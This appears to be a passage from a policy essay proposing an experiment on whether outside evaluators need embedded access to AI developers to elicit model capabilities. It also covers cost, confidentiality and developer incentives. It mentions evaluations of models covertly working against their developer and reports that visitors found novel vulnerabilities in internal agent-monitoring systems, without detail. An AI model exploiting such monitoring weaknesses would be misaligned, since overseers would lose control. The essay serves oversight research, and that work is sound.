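OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because the projects are brief, the assessors can't use OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff.

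| Host | Evaluator | Known terms | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, employee-like access | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Needs approval to publish | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Early stage | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI |
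| OpenAI | METR | Selected data from one training run | Misaligned behaviour during that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers inside OpenAI | The model's internals during training |

Most of these projects don't measure how high a score the evaluators can get from a model. METR's agreement with OpenAI allows elicitation experiments, but they are meant to bring out misbehaviour rather than ability. The projects also change access and contact together, so if METR's results improved, we couldn't tell which had helped.

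A small addition would make METR's stay much more informative. In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an ordinary programming interface on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. The six people now inside Anthropic and METR colleagues who stayed outside could both repeat those tests on the same model, using only that interface. Both groups would benefit from having seen the tasks before, so any advantage for the insiders would come from what they learned at Anthropic, or from differences between the people METR chose to send and those it didn't.

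That advantage could still include secrets, but it couldn't come from better access or from a different organisation's culture or hiring. With only two groups, the result would be suggestive at best. It would be better still if METR chose at random who moves in.

METR lists two shorter visits that have already taken place, each lasting three weeks. One of its staff looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents in March 2026, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI in October. On both visits they found vulnerabilities that METR calls novel, so outsiders can find things within weeks that a developer's staff have missed. That is some evidence against the need for a long apprenticeship, but finding weaknesses in a monitoring system is a different job from elicitation, and the visitors may have learned a lot from their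 hosts.

### Cost

The full experiment would cost about $4.6 million. Forty-eight pairs working eight hours a day for 30 days would put in about 23,000 hours, which comes to $3.5 million at an assumed $150 an hour. Computing at $20,000 per team would add about $1 million, and the transcript review $0.1 million. The total is about 6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

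Skilled people are harder to get for this experiment than money. A developer arm of 12 pairs would take 24 of the company's best testers away from their work for six weeks, possibly just before a release. Charnock and colleagues list staff time among the main obstacles to outside testing in general. But the developer arm can be small, because it only has to measure the large gap between the developer and the unaided outsiders. Four or five pairs would probably be enough, and they could host the joint-work teams during the preparation period.

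### Confidentiality

Developers may also refuse to put their best methods in a document for outsiders, because they guard this kind of information closely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

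The experiment can be useful without publishing such details. Readers need the scores, the hours, the numbers of teams and the registered plan, but the organiser can keep the protocol private. Other researchers couldn't test it, which is a real loss, but the organiser could release it a year or two later, when the model is obsolete.

The participants will still remember what they learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Confidentiality agreements do little to stop people from using habits they don't know they have picked up. Using a model that the developer has already replaced would reduce the risk, but outsiders may know that model well by then, so the gap might be smaller.

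Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms of that review let it veto the whole text. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. A developer has more to protect when an evaluator sees more, so it would be best to agree before the experiment starts that the developer can't withhold any scores.

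### What the developer stands to gain

A developer has an interest in the result, because if elicitation skill turns out to be tacit, regulators will depend on people whom developers have trained. A developer that prefers this outcome could write a poor protocol, which would make it seem that outsiders need contact with skilled people to learn elicitation.

The organiser can check the protocol against what the developer's own teams do in the experiment. The harness logs every prompt, tool and setting those teams use, so a reviewer can list the techniques in the logs and mark the ones the protocol leaves out. If the teams use 30 techniques and the protocol describes 12, the developer hasn't made a serious attempt to write its skill down. The organiser could also pay the protocol's writers according to how well the outside teams do.

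The writers could use OpenAI's general lessons on designing evaluations, published in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), as a first draft. They would have to add to it, because a document that a company has published is unlikely to contain its secrets.

Harmless tasks with commercial value would give the developer arm the best motive to do well. A company may want its model to look capable at programming and harmless at weapons design, so its staff have a reason to try hard on the first but not the second.

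Developers shouldn't choose which of their staff take part. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak with and in many cases approves the members of the research teams. A developer could influence the contact share by sending its most or least talkative engineers, so the organiser should choose the hosts at random from everyone who does the work.

Those engineers must also feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them publicly said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. A host who has read about the case may stick to what the protocol already contains, and two weeks of joint work would then add little even if the skill is tacit. The developer could reduce this risk by giving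 each host written permission, before the first session, to discuss anything about elicitation.
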